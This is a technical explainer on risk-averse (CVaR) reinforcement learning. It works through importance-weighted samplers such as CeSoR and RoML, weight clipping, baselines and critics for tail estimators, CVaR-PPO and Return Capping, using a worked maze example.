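The β-quantile guarantees that at least 20% of the batch contributes to the fit. Once more than 20% of the batch falls below the original α-quantile, that quantile becomes the threshold, which stops the sampler from moving to ever more extreme conditions.

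If a policy always uses the short path and 80 of the first 400 episodes have a guard, the original 5% quantile is −34.4. The 80th-worst return comes from the guarded episode with the smallest payment and is just below 10, so it sets the threshold and the sampler selects the 80 guarded episodes. All weights are 1 at this stage. C₁ averages 1 and C₂ averages about 32, so the new parameters are (1, 32). With only 79 guards, the threshold would be exactly 10, all 400 episodes would qualify, and the parameters would barely move. Such ties are less of a problem in the real maze, where path lengths vary.

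In the second batch, every episode has a guard and a weight of 0.2. A quarter of the payments exceed 44.4 points, so about 100 episodes have returns below −34.4. The 20% quantile of this batch is lower, at −41.5, so the threshold is −34.4. The selected payments average 44.4 + 32 = 76.4, and the parameters become (1, 76.4).

A third update doesn't change them, apart from sampling noise. The payments are larger now, but the weights correct for this, so the weighted average of payments above 44.4 is still 76.4. The sampled episodes have an average return of −66.4, which equals the short path's CVaR, and 56% of them fall in the original tail.

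### Reference episodes and clipped weights

After the first update, D_φ no longer produces episodes without a guard, although they make up 80% of the original distribution. Reweighting can't correct for this, because there are no such episodes to weight. If the learner rescaled the remaining weights to sum to one, its estimate of the original 5% quantile would be −85.9 instead of −34.4. The sampler couldn't recover either, because the average of C₁ would be 1 in every later batch.

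Greenberg and colleagues respond by restricting D_φ to distributions that keep every context possible, and by drawing a fixed share of each batch, usually 20%, from the original distribution. These reference episodes are most useful when the hard conditions change. Once the agent takes the long path, the guard has no effect on returns, so the episodes below the threshold are a random mix of contexts. With exact weights, the reference episodes would then lower the guard's probability from 100% to about 56% in one update and to 20% in the next. In the actual maze run, the sampler drew expensive guards at first and gradually returned to the original distribution after the agent learned to avoid the short path.

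Reference episodes also add noise. At (1, 76.4), the batch contains 320 sampled episodes, about 179 of them in the tail, and 80 reference episodes, about four of them in the tail. The effective sample size is

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

The effective sample size is 119 for the sampled tail episodes alone. It falls to 65 when the four reference episodes are included, because each of those has a weight of 1 while the others average 0.09. That is still far more than the 20 tail episodes available to GCVaR.

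The quantile estimate loses more accuracy because CeSoR computes it only from the reference episodes. In the maze, it is the fourth-worst return out of 80. On the short path, its typical error is about 16 points, compared with 7 when all 400 episodes are available. In the fork at p = 1/2, this larger error would outweigh the benefit of the sampler, giving a typical gradient error of about 6.5, compared with 3.5 for GCVaR. The fork is an unfavourable case because all its tail episodes have the same score. When the average tail score is close to zero, the error in the quantile hardly matters.

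The last safeguard is clipping, in which Greenberg and colleagues replace any weight below 1/5 with 1/5 and any weight above 5 with 5. This is for numerical stability, so that no single episode dominates an update. At (1, 76.4), the correct weight is below 1/5 for every payment over 48 points, which includes nearly the whole tail. Clipping raises these weights, so the average shortfall estimated from the sampled episodes is about 171 points instead of 32. More data won't remove this error, and CeSoR's convergence proof doesn't cover it because the proof assumes exact weights.

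### CeSoR on three tasks

In each update, CeSoR draws the reference and sampled contexts, runs the episodes, refits φ, lowers α′ if scheduled, and applies the weighted GCVaR update at level α′. All three experiments used 400 episodes per update, and α′ reached the target α after 80% of training. The researchers tested the current policy every ten updates and kept the policy with the best validation CVaR.

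| | Maze | Driving | Servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| Updates | 250 | 500 | 100 |
| Reference episodes | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| Sampler controls | Guard's probability and average payment | Probabilities of the leader's five actions | Frequency of sudden peaks in demand |

In the maze, CeSoR learned the long path and achieved a CVaR of −7, far above GCVaR's −32. CeSoR's CVaR is lower than the 2 points calculated by hand because the full maze has random starting points and noisy moves. A return of −7 corresponds to a 23-step route to the goal.

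In the driving game, the agent follows another car for 30 seconds and has to stay close without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds the leader drives straight, accelerates, slows down, changes lane or makes an emergency stop. An emergency stop has only a 0.2% chance each time, so about 4% of episodes contain one. The agent's observations arrive 0.7 seconds late. CeSoR's sampler made turns and emergency stops more common. CeSoR's CVaR cost (the CVaR with its sign reversed) was 28% lower than those of the other two methods. Its agent kept a safer distance, used the accelerator and brake less, and avoided the rare collisions that the ordinary policy gradient's agent had. GCVaR had a worse CVaR than even the ordinary policy gradient.

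The third task is to choose how many servers should handle user requests over an hour. Waiting users and running servers both cost money. About once every 72 episodes, the request rate suddenly doubles. A new server takes two minutes to start. CeSoR's CVaR cost was 44% lower than the ordinary policy gradient's and 17% lower than GCVaR's. Its average cost was 7% higher than the ordinary policy gradient's and 33% lower than GCVaR's. GCVaR's agent ran eight servers all the time, while CeSoR's ran five and added more during a peak. Removing either the sampler or the schedule made both the mean and the CVaR worse, as in the driving game.

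The published intervals measure variation between episodes, and Greenberg and colleagues report no repeated training runs with different random seeds. They retrained the agents for the driving and server ablations, and the returns changed slightly. They report no such check for the maze.

### Whether the sampler preserves risk aversion

Greenberg and colleagues write that the sampler "preserves risk aversion despite the soft risk". The idea is that early in training, while the objective is still close to the plain average, the agent meets so many expensive guards that it never learns to prefer the short path.

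Exact importance weights would prevent this. They make each expensive guard count for less, in proportion to how much more common the sampler makes it. At every α′, the expected gradient is then the same with or without the sampler, and the researchers use this cancellation in their convergence proof. At α′ = 100%, the expected gradient favours the short path whatever contexts the sampler draws. So something other than the expected, exactly weighted gradient must explain the difference between CeSoR and the schedule alone.

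Clipping is a strong candidate. Suppose the sampler raises the guard's probability to 90% and leaves the average payment at 32. The short path beats the long path by 8 points without a guard and loses by an average of 24 with one. The correct weights are 0.8/0.1 = 8 without a guard and 0.2/0.9 ≈ 0.22 with one, so the short path's average advantage is

0.1 × 8 × 8 − 0.9 × 0.22 × 24 = 6.4 − 4.8 = 1.6

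as in the original maze. Clipping reduces the weight of 8 to 5, which reduces the first term to 4.0 and the total to −0.8. The learner now prefers the long path although α′ is still 100%.

The table gives the gradient in the fork at p = 1/2 and α′ = 100% for several settings of the sampler, with 20% reference episodes in each batch. A negative gradient favours the long path. For each setting, the gradient has the same sign for every p between 0 and 1.

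| Guard's probability | Average payment | Exact weights | Clipped weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| 90% | 32 | +0.4 | −0.08 |
| 50% | 76 | +0.4 | −0.3 |
| 90% | 76 | +0.4 | −1.7 |

Clipping can therefore produce the claimed effect by itself, from the first few updates on. It would also help in the driving game. If the sampler raised the probability of an emergency stop from 0.2% to 5% and scaled down the probabilities of the leader's other actions in proportion, the correct weight would be 0.10 for an episode with one stop. It would be 0.004 for an episode with two stops, and clipping would raise both weights to 0.2.

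Lower variance is a weaker explanation. It lets the learner follow the expected gradient more closely, but with exact weights that gradient leads towards the short path for much of the schedule. Less noise would help mainly near the end, when the gradient leads away from the short path. By then, the agent in the full maze has almost stopped trying the long path.

The Adam optimiser may also contribute. It takes larger steps in the gradient's average direction when the gradient is less noisy. It also scales each parameter separately, so the sampler could change which moves the agent learns fastest. Neither effect systematically favours the long path.

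The ablations show that CeSoR needs both of its parts in the maze, but not whether the sampler or clipping kept it off the short path, because the full method has both and the schedule-only version has neither. Running CeSoR with unclipped weights over several seeds would separate the effects of the sampler and clipping.

### Where the sampler falls short

The method needs some control over the training conditions, a restriction that Luo and Delage also point out. A simulator usually provides that control. In the real world, a company can choose the roads and hours for its test drives, but it can't make other drivers brake harder. Computing the weights also requires knowing the original distribution of the contexts. If the context captures only some of the environment's chance events, the sampler can't make bad outcomes of the others more common.

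The designer must also choose a family of distributions that can represent the hard conditions. In the server task, the ideal sampler would put exactly one peak in most episodes, but in the chosen family, the number of peaks follows a binomial distribution. With an average of one rare peak per episode, about 37% of episodes have none, 37% have one and 26% have more. CeSoR still did well with this family, except when β was 30%. That failure was easy to spot because the average return of the sampled episodes stayed close to the average under the original conditions. The maze and driving results were similar for all values of β between 5% and 30%.

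A very small α also makes the quantile hard to estimate. With 80 reference episodes and α = 1%, as in the driving game, the estimate is the worst of the 80 returns. A larger share of reference episodes would improve the estimate but leave fewer episodes for hard contexts.

### Samplers that leave out the weights

*Train Hard, Fight Easy* (Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues, 2023) uses the same cross-entropy sampler for meta-reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to adapt to a new task within a few episodes. A task, such as controlling a robot with an unusual body mass, is a context that stays fixed during those episodes. The objective is the CVaR over tasks, which is the agent's expected return averaged over the hardest 5% of tasks. Luck within a task averages out because the objective uses each task's expected return.

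RoML uses importance weights only to estimate the quantile and refit the sampler. The learning step weights all episodes equally, so the agent maximises an ordinary average over mostly hard tasks. This is the unweighted calculation that favoured the long path over staying away. It uses successful episodes as well as failures, so a policy that usually fails still has a gradient if it sometimes succeeds. But if the sampler's distribution D_φ doesn't match the hardest tasks, the agent optimises for the wrong mixture, and larger batches won't correct this.

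One experiment used a maze with a short route over an exposed bridge and a longer, safe route. Rain, which varies in intensity between tasks, makes the bridge slippery and lowers the return from crossing it. At α = 1%, a risk-neutral agent learned to cross the bridge, while RoML learned to take the detour without a risk schedule. A simpler method, which kept only the episodes from the worst tasks in each batch, also did so, but learned more slowly. This method discards most of the data, but because it selects tasks instead of episodes, the data it keeps still includes successes under hard conditions.

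On simulated walking and running robots, with α = 5% and 30 training runs per method, RoML had a higher average CVaR than the risk-neutral method it started from in all 18 comparisons. Some gains were negligible, such as from 1,140 to 1,141, and the mean return fell in 13 of the 18. The simpler method failed to learn on any version of the running robot. With varying body mass, for example, its CVaR was 38, compared with 1,072 for the risk-neutral method VariBAD and 1,259 for RoML. CeSoR reached 902 on the same task, but it ran on PPO, which isn't a meta-learning method.

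The researchers also replaced the cross-entropy sampler with one that tried 100 random tasks, kept the five with the lowest returns, and used only those for the rest of training. The table gives the CVaR on four versions of the running robot. The last three versions vary ten physical properties at once.

| Version | VariBAD | Memorised tasks | RoML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass, head size and damping | 835 | 839 | 935 |
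| Ten properties, set a | 1,126 | 1,056 | 1,227 |
| Ten properties, set b | 1,536 | 1,340 | 1,697 |
| Ten properties, set c | 988 | 978 | 999 |

Training on a few tasks that were hard for an early policy was no better than ordinary training, and often worse. The benefit of sampling hard tasks more often depended on updating the sampler as the agent improved and on generalising to tasks it hadn't yet tried.

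Leaving out the weights has a justification in another formula for CVaR:

CVaR = min over Q of E_Q[R], where Q(τ) ≤ P(τ)/α for every τ

CVaR is the lowest average return an adversary can force when it may make any outcome up to 1/α times as likely. The adversary's worst choice is to draw only from the worst α fraction of outcomes. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this definition to connect CVaR with robustness to modelling errors, since an agent that does well under every distribution the adversary may choose is also protected if its model of the environment is wrong within the same limit.

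*Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning* (Curi, Jegelka and colleagues, 2019) turns the formula into a game between a sampler and a model for supervised learning, where the model learns from a fixed set of N labelled examples. The sampler starts by choosing all examples equally often, then favours those with high losses, but no example may have a probability above 1/(αN). The model takes ordinary gradient steps on the chosen examples, without importance weights. If the model can nearly minimise the average loss for any given mixture of examples, the expected gap between its CVaR after T steps and the best possible CVaR on the training set shrinks as √(N log N / T).

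On an image classification task, this method took 7 passes through the data to reach 85% training accuracy, compared with 9 for ordinary training. Optimising the CVaR directly with randomly chosen examples never got above 70%. On several classification tasks, the direct method achieved a low CVaR by giving nearly equal probability to every answer. This avoids large losses but is useless for prediction, just as staying away in the maze avoids the worst outcomes without completing the task.

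Curi and colleagues' sampler keeps a separate weight for each example, so it needs no parametric family and can handle hard cases that have nothing in common. The cross-entropy method can cover infinitely many contexts, as long as similar contexts are similarly hard. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) still uses Curi and colleagues' sampler as a comparison method.

More recent work continues both lines. *Fast and Robust* (2025) covers task sampling for agents in randomised environments and, like RoML, defines CVaR over tasks. In general stochastic optimisation, *An adaptive importance sampling algorithm for risk-averse optimization* (2025) starts from methods that use small, noisy samples far from the optimum and larger ones close to it. *Exponential Adaptive Smoothing and Importance Sampling for Optimization of the Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) alternates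 between updating an adversarial distribution and solving an easier problem with samples from it. These samples come from the tail, so the method needs no separate sampler.

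## Baselines and critics for tail estimators

Baselines and critics can reduce noise using only the data the learner already has, whereas CeSoR's sampler needs some control over the environment. A baseline is a quantity subtracted from the return, usually to make the gradient estimate less noisy. A critic is a learned function that predicts future return, and its predictions provide a baseline that varies with the situation. Both are standard in ordinary policy gradients, but some CVaR methods apply them after selecting the worst episodes, which changes the gradient itself.

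### Why a baseline is free over all episodes but not in the tail

Let the baseline b(s) depend on the state. Once the agent is in state s, b(s) is a fixed number, and the probabilities of the actions sum to one. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) uses this for a one-line proof that the baseline adds no bias:

E[b(s) ∇log π(a | s)] = b(s) Σ_a ∇π(a | s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0

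The argument covers anything known before the agent samples its action, so the baseline may use the rewards collected so far, even if the policy ignores them.

In the tail the argument fails, because the learner keeps an episode only if it turns out badly, and that depends on the action. For a fixed threshold c, the gradient of P(R ≤ c) is the average of S over all episodes, counting only those with R ≤ c. Dividing by P(R ≤ c) gives

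E[S | R ≤ c] = ∇log P(R ≤ c)

The average score over tail episodes is the direction that makes tail episodes more likely. In the fork at p = 1/2, every tail episode has a score of 1/2. The chance of a return below the threshold is proportional to p, and the derivative of log p is 1 − p, which is also 1/2.

The derivation of GCVaR showed that subtracting c instead of q adds q − c times this direction to the gradient. After selecting the worst episodes, the learner must therefore subtract q from the return, or q − y_t if it counts only the rewards after step t, where y_t is the reward so far. Any other baseline has to be applied to the whole batch. The exception is an action that can't change whether the episode ends in the tail, such as a move made after the guard has taken 80 points. Its average score is zero even among tail episodes, so any baseline is harmless there.

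*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with a similar problem at the other end of the distribution. Its estimator averages over the K successful samples in a batch of N. The usual proof that a baseline adds no bias fails because K depends on all the samples. The method subtracts the average score of the full batch, which has an expected value of zero. Each success then has weight 1/K − 1/N and each failure −1/N.

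### Bringing the other episodes back

The same approach works for CVaR. Write X for the shortfall, max(q − R, 0). The shorter derivation of the CVaR gradient gave

∇CVaR = −(1/α) E[S × X]

This is an average over all episodes, although X is zero for most of them. GCVaR is therefore an ordinary policy gradient in which each episode earns a single reward at the end, −X/α. For a fixed q, any constant b can be subtracted from the shortfall:

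∇CVaR = −(1/α) E[S × (X − b)]

In the earlier batch of 20 episodes with α = 0.2, the three nonzero shortfalls were 64, 31 and 12, so the average shortfall across all 20 was 5.35. Setting b = 5.35 changes the weights as follows.

| Return | GCVaR weight | Weight with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| −71 | −16 | −14.66 |
| −38 | −7.75 | −6.41 |
| −19 | −3 | −1.66 |
| Each of the other 17 | 0 | +1.34 |

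All 20 episodes now influence the update, but an episode with a return of −4 gets the same weight as one with a return of 10. The baseline reinforces whatever the agent did in episodes that avoided the tail, without favoring the better ones.

### The best constant

For a single parameter, subtracting b leaves the expected gradient unchanged, so the best b is the one that minimises the second moment:

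E[S²(X − b)²] = E[S²X²] − 2b E[S²X] + b² E[S²]

Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives

b* = E[S²X] / E[S²]

*Physical policy gradient theorem for in situ stochastic-adjoint training* (2026) and *KL for a KL* (2026) derive the same formula for other kinds of reward. The best constant baseline lowers the second moment of the gradient estimate by E[S²X]²/E[S²]. With many parameters, the squared length of the score vector replaces S².

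Suppose now that the size of the score is unrelated to the shortfall. Then b* is simply the average shortfall, and the fraction of the second moment that it removes is E[X]²/E[X²]. With exponential shortfalls of mean m, as in the earlier noise calculation, this fraction is

(αm)² / (2αm²) = α/2

That is 2.5% at α = 5% and 0.5% at α = 1%. In general the fraction is α/K, where K is the measure of tail weight from the same calculation. K is never below 1, so the fraction is never more than α. In the fork at p = 1/2 with 400 episodes and a known q, the typical error of the gradient falls only from 5.00 to 4.93, because a constant close to zero can't cancel much of a quantity that is usually zero and occasionally very large.

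The gain is larger when rare actions cause the bad outcomes, because tail episodes then have larger scores than the rest. If the fork's policy takes the short path in only 10% of episodes and α is 1%, the best constant baseline removes 4.5% of the variance. No constant baseline can remove more than 10% in the fork as long as every tail episode includes a payment to the guard.

Subtracting the average shortfall can even do harm. If the policy takes the short path in 90% of episodes and α is 5%, it raises the second moment by 17.5%, while the best constant lowers it by 0.3%. *ABC* (2026) has a simpler example of the same effect in ordinary policy gradients. An agent chooses between rewards of 0 and 1, taking the better option with probability p, and the baseline is its exact expected reward, p. The baseline changes the variance from p(1 − p)³ to p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)², which is an increase whenever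 p is above 2/3 and a 64-fold increase at p = 0.9. The best constant, 1 − p, removes the variance completely. In practice, as *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) notes, the squared score usually takes too much computation, so most methods use the expected reward anyway.

Estimating the quantile from the batch can remove even the small benefit of a baseline. In the fork at p = 1/2, the baseline helps when the quantile q is known because batches with too many short-path episodes also tend to have too many tail episodes. GCVaR uses the same number of tail episodes in every batch, so this correlation disappears and the baseline raises the typical error from 3.5 to 3.6.

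A constant baseline doesn't remove a tail barrier either. At a barrier every shortfall is zero, so the best constant is also zero and the update doesn't change. Any other constant gives all episodes the same nonzero weight, so the policy moves at random while the expected update remains zero.

Jeong and Hong point out that in their option-exercise task, subtracting a constant baseline from every date's reward leaves each estimate unchanged. Their estimator averages over the agent's random choice of date by using the probability of exercising at every possible date. For each simulated price path, these probabilities sum to one, so their gradients sum to zero on every path, not just on average.

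### What a critic can predict

A critic can do better than a constant because the risk of a bad return changes during an episode. A baseline helps by removing variation that is predictable from the state, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains. For CVaR, the quantity to predict is the final shortfall:

V(s, y) = E[X | current state s, reward so far y]

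The gradient then uses X − V(s_t, y_t) for the action at step t. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) defines an equivalent function of the state and the remaining budget, q − y. This budget is the reward the agent still needs to stay out of the tail.

The next table applies this to the fork at p = 1/2 and α = 5%. The last column shows the share of the second moment that the critic removes for an action taken at that point, assuming the size of the action's score is unrelated to the shortfall.

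| What the critic knows | Predicted shortfall | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the episode | 1.6 | 2.5% |
| Chosen path, before the guard | 3.2 on the short path, 0 on the long path | 5% |
| Position after the guard, but not the reward so far | 3.2 on the short path, 0 on the long path | 5% |
| Position after the guard and the reward so far | The exact shortfall | 100% |

The last two rows show why the critic's input should include the reward so far. An agent that has lost no points and one that has lost 80 can be at the same position, and a critic that is given only the position has to predict 3.2 for both.

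In the earlier version of the fork with nine irrelevant decisions, 400 episodes gave a gradient estimate with a relative error of 100%. If all nine decisions come after the guard, a perfect critic removes their noise and the error falls to 31%, which reduces the variance by a factor of about ten. If they come before the guard, the error hardly changes. The critic also does little for the choice between the two paths, because the agent makes it before anyone can tell whether the episode will go badly. Such a critic prevents undeserved blame for later actions, but it doesn't produce more bad episodes to learn from.

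If a critic also takes the chosen action as input, its prediction can replace the sampled shortfall. In the fork, the critic predicts 3.2 for the short path and 0 for the long path, which average 1.6. A short-path episode contributes −(1/0.05) × 1/2 × (3.2 − 1.6) = −16. A long-path episode contributes −(1/0.05) × (−1/2) × (0 − 1.6), which is also −16. Every episode gives the exact gradient, including those that GCVaR ignores.

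The prediction still has to be learned from data. Estimating the 3.2 to within 10% takes about 1,900 short-path episodes, or nearly ten batches. The gain comes from combining data across batches, but the policy and q change while those batches are collected. An out-of-date prediction biases the gradient, whereas an inaccurate critic used only as a baseline does not.

### Critics built for CVaR

*Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs* (2014) developed actor-critic methods for CVaR, in which a policy and a critic learn together, and proved that these methods converge to locally optimal policies. More recent work tries to give the critic a denser signal.

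Kim and Min (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization via Predictive CVaR Policy Gradient*, replace the yes-or-no question of whether an episode is in the tail with a prediction that changes at every step. The basis is the identity

CVaR = (1/α) E[ Σ_t r_t × P(R ≤ q | events up to step t) ]

In the fork at p = 1/2, the predicted tail probability is 5% at the start and 10% once the agent is on the short path. After the guard it is either 0 or 1. Early rewards therefore count a little in every episode, instead of fully in a few and not at all in the others. A separate learning procedure estimates the probabilities. The identity concerns the value of CVaR, and the gradient of CVaR must still account for how actions change the chance of landing in the tail. *Predictive CVaR Q-learning* (Kim and Min, 2026) extends the idea to a method that learns action values recursively and also uses all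 episodes.

This probability is closely related to the shifting risk level in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025). After a run of good luck, only very bad outcomes in the rest of the episode can still bring it into the tail, so the agent becomes more cautious about those outcomes.

Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, object that Kim and Min's recursive method needs two learned functions and works only for tasks of limited length. They also identify a problem in the standard formulation, whose only reward is the shortfall at the end. In a discounted task that never ends, that reward never arrives, so the only consistent solution for a critic with bounded predictions is to predict zero everywhere.

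Their remedy spreads the shortfall over the episode. Without discounting, the reward for a step that changes the total from y to y′ is

max(q − y, 0) − max(q − y′, 0)

These rewards add up to a constant minus the final shortfall, so the objective stays the same. For example, suppose the agent takes the short path with q = −34.4 and loses 60 points to the guard on the third of the six steps. The total falls to −63, which is 28.6 below q, so the reward for that step is −28.6. The next two steps each have a reward of −1, and the last has a reward of +15 because it reaches the goal. The rewards sum to −15.6, which matches the final return of −50, 15.6 below q.

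With these step rewards, a policy gradient can again ignore the rewards from before each action. This amounts to using the shortfall so far as a baseline, which doesn't have to be learned. If the guard takes 120 points instead of 60, the final shortfall is 75.6, but the rewards after the guard still add up to +13, so the size of the payment no longer counts against later moves. Muni and colleagues use the step rewards in value iteration and Q-learning, not in policy gradients, but the sum is the same for any method.

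### CVaR-PPO

Mead and colleagues introduced CVaR-PPO as a stronger comparison method than GCVaR, which has no critic. PPO limits how far one update can change the probability of an action. CVaR-PPO applies it as follows:

1. Run a batch of episodes and keep only the worst fraction α.
2. For each action in these episodes, compute the advantage, which is roughly how much better the later rewards were than the critic predicted.
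3. Update the policy with PPO, using these advantages.
4. Train the critic on the same episodes.

The critic correctly takes the reward so far, y, as an input, but it learns the average future reward of episodes that end in the tail. The only generally valid baseline for those episodes is q − y, where q is the return quantile that bounds the tail. With the learned baseline, the advantages compare bad episodes with other bad episodes, so an action gets credit for making bad outcomes milder but not for making them rarer.

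This can reverse the sign of the gradient. Suppose an agent chooses between actions A and B with equal probability, α is 5%, and q is −10. After A, 9% of episodes end in the tail, with an average return of −30. After B, 1% do, with an average return of −40. B is much safer because its expected shortfall below q is 0.3 points, compared with 1.8 for A. But the agent chose A in 90% of the tail episodes, so the average tail return is −31. Relative to that average, the mean advantage is +1 for A and −9 for B, so the learner shifts towards A.

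The next table compares the expected gradients for three choices of the subtracted number. A positive gradient favours A in the second-to-last column and a higher θ in the last column. The normal example is the earlier one, with mean θ = 10 and α = 50%.

| Subtracted number | Fork at p = 1/2 | Actions A and B | Normal example |
|---|---|---|---|
| q (correct) | −16 | −7.5 | 1 |
| Average return of the tail | 0 | +0.9 | 0.36 |
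| Zero | −22 | −11.5 | −7 |

The middle row shows what CVaR-PPO would do in these one-decision problems at the start of an update if its critic were perfectly trained. More data would not correct the bias, but in the normal example the bias only makes the gradient smaller. In long episodes, many actions affect how bad the outcome is without affecting whether it is bad. For those actions the critic removes noise and adds little bias, which may be why CVaR-PPO beats GCVaR in some of Mead and colleagues' tasks.

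At a tail barrier, a perfect critic predicts the tied return exactly, so the advantages are zero and CVaR-PPO gets stuck like GCVaR. An untrained critic may predict a higher return, which gives all the failures negative advantages, and the update then makes them less likely. This error could occasionally free a policy that a correct estimator would leave stuck.

### EPOpt

EPOpt, which trains robots under varied physics, also fits its baseline, a linear function with time-varying features, only to the worst episodes. Rajeswaran and colleagues justify this baseline by citing Tamar and colleagues' proof that the gradient is inconsistent without one. But that proof requires the baseline to be q, which is different from a good prediction of the tail's returns.

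The experiment ran the final phase of the hopping robot's training, on the worst 10% of episodes, with and without the baseline. Without it, the average return dropped quickly. The robot earns a bonus for every step it stays upright, so returns are mostly large and positive. With nothing subtracted, the learner reinforces its worst episodes, as the naive estimator does. The experiment shows that subtracting zero is a bad choice, but it didn't test subtracting q, so it doesn't show whether the baseline works better than q.

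EPOpt's baseline is easier to justify than CVaR-PPO's, because EPOpt's stated objective is a CVaR over physical models, with each model judged by its expected return. The policy can't change how often a model occurs, so Hong and Liu's formula applies, and the gradient is the average of the ordinary policy gradients for the worst models. If the learner keeps all the episodes from those models, good and bad, the expected score is zero and any baseline is valid.

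EPOpt's actual algorithm runs one episode per model and selects by that episode's return. If physics mostly determines the return, this comes close to selecting the worst models, and the bias is small. If the robot's random actions matter more, EPOpt has the same bias as CVaR-PPO. The same reasoning applies to RA-RLHF, which trains language models on the worst episodes with a critic. Its bias should be small if the prompts, rather than the language model's own words, determine which episodes are worst.

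### Combining a critic with the correct gradient

With PPO, the learner can keep every episode in the batch, give each one a final reward of −X/α or the equivalent step rewards, and train a critic on all of them, with the reward so far as an input. For a fixed q, this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, so the usual baselines are valid.

At α = 5%, the final shortfall is zero in 95% of episodes, so the critic has few informative examples. Giving the critic the threshold as an additional input can provide more. As long as the policy itself doesn't depend on the threshold, the learner can recompute each episode's shortfall for a higher threshold, such as the 20% quantile, and train the critic on both. Muni and colleagues' algorithms use a related property to learn policies for all risk levels in a single run. The policy gradient would still use the shortfall below the 5% quantile,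 so the additional examples would improve the critic without changing the objective.

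## Capping returns instead of discarding episodes

Return Capping, the method of Mead and colleagues, trains PPO and a critic on every episode in the batch, but replaces each return R with min(R, C), where C is a cap. If C = 2, a return of 10 counts as 2, while a return of −50 is unchanged. Raising a return that is already above the cap doesn't improve the objective, so training concentrates on the episodes below it. The cap can also be higher than the current policy's α-quantile, which lets the method get past a tail barrier.

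### Why the right cap gives the right policy

Let q_opt be the α-quantile of the CVaR-optimal policy's returns. Mead and colleagues prove that if the cap C equals q_opt, any policy that maximises E[min(R, C)] also maximises CVaR. The proof has four steps.

1. The mean of the capped return is an average over its quantiles, E[min(R, C)] = ∫₀¹ min(q_u, C) du. Split this integral at u = α.
2. A cap can only lower a return, so the part below α is at most ∫₀^α q_u du, which equals α times the policy's CVaR. This is at most α times the best possible CVaR.
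3. No capped return exceeds C, so the part above α is at most (1 − α)C.
4. The CVaR-optimal policy reaches both limits. Its quantiles below level α are no higher than q_opt, so the cap leaves them alone, and its quantiles above α are at least q_opt, so the cap turns them all into q_opt. Any other policy that maximises the capped mean must also reach both limits, and to reach the first it needs the best possible CVaR.

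Luo and Delage get the same objective from the maximum formula for CVaR. Since min(R, C) = C − max(C − R, 0), setting y = C in that formula gives

C − E[max(C − R, 0)] / α = (E[min(R, C)] − (1 − α)C) / α

For a fixed C, maximising the left-hand side is the same as maximising E[min(R, C)]. CVaR is the maximum of the left-hand side over all C, so any other cap gives a lower bound on CVaR. At C = −20 and α = 5%, the bound is close to the true CVaR for the maze's short path, but for the long path it is −20, far below the true value of 2.

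The proof is about the best policy and doesn't show that training will find it. The learner also doesn't know q_opt in advance.

### The same gradient at the current quantile

Suppose the learner sets C to the current policy's quantile q and treats it as fixed. The expected score is zero, so

∇E[min(R, q)] = −E[S × max(q − R, 0)] = α ∇CVaR

This is GCVaR's expected gradient multiplied by α. In the earlier batch of 20 episodes with α = 0.2, capping at −7 sets 17 of the returns to −7. Subtracting the average capped return and dividing by αN then gives the same weights as GCVaR with the average shortfall as a baseline.

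Mead and colleagues attribute the method's efficiency to its use of all episodes. But a cap at the current quantile gives all the good episodes the same return, so the learner gets no information about which of them were better. At a tail barrier, every capped return is the same, so the gradient is still zero. Any improvement over GCVaR must therefore come from the critic, from assigning credit to single steps, or from a cap that differs from the current quantile.

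Only the last of these changes the expected gradient. If a fraction α′ of the current policy's episodes return less than C, capping at C gives α′ times the gradient of the CVaR at level α′. A fixed cap therefore works like a risk schedule that responds to training. When the policy is poor, most episodes return less than C, and the learner uses nearly all of them. As the policy improves, α′ shrinks, and if C = q_opt, α′ reaches α at the optimum.

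### The algorithm

Let R_t be the total reward up to and including step t. One update works as follows:

1. Run a batch of episodes with the current policy, which receives the reward so far as part of its state.
2. Replace the reward at each step with min(R_t, C) − min(R_{t−1}, C).
3. Update the policy and the critic with PPO, using all the episodes.
4. Compute the α-quantile q̂ of the uncapped returns and move the cap towards it: C ← C + η(q̂ − C).
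5. If C is now below a chosen minimum C_min, set it to C_min. Training also starts with C = C_min.

The step rewards add up to min(R, C) − min(0, C), which differs from the capped return only by a constant. They match Muni and colleagues' undiscounted step rewards, with C in place of q. With a cap of −20 in the maze, the first 20 steps give zero reward. An agent that reaches the goal on step 25 receives −1 for each of steps 21 to 24 and then +4 at the goal, for a total of zero. The episode's final return is −9, above the cap, so it has no shortfall.

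Luo and Delage point out that this sum is correct only without discounting, and they set the discount factor to 1 when they test the method. Mead and colleagues report using a discount factor of 0.99 in all their experiments, so their learner optimised a slightly different objective from the one in the proof.

The step size η was between 0.2 and 0.8. A small η averages the noisy quantile estimates over several batches, but it also makes the cap lag below the current quantile while the policy is improving. Fewer than a fraction α of episodes then fall below the cap.

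The minimum cap keeps this from happening early in training. It must not exceed q_opt for the proof to remain useful. The CVaR of any policy meets this condition, because it can't exceed the best CVaR, which can't exceed q_opt. The designer can often calculate the CVaR of a policy that does nothing. A cap at exactly that value would leave the barrier in place, so Mead and colleagues suggest going slightly higher and assume the result is still below q_opt. Two other safe choices are the CVaRs of a random policy and the risk-neutral policy. In the original maze, the risk-neutral policy's CVaR of −66.4 would be safe but useless, because it is below the −32 that an agent gets by staying away.

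### Three caps in the maze

The table gives the mean capped return of each strategy. On the short path with a cap of −20, for example, the return is below the cap only if the guard takes more than 30 points. This happens with probability 0.2 × e^(−30/32) ≈ 7.8%, and the return is then 32 points below the cap on average, so the mean is −20 − 0.078 × 32 ≈ −22.5.

| Cap | Short path | Long path | Staying away |
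|---|---|---|---|
| −32 | −33.7 | −32 | −32 |
| −20 | −22.5 | −20 | −32 |
| 2 | −3.0 | 2 | −32 |
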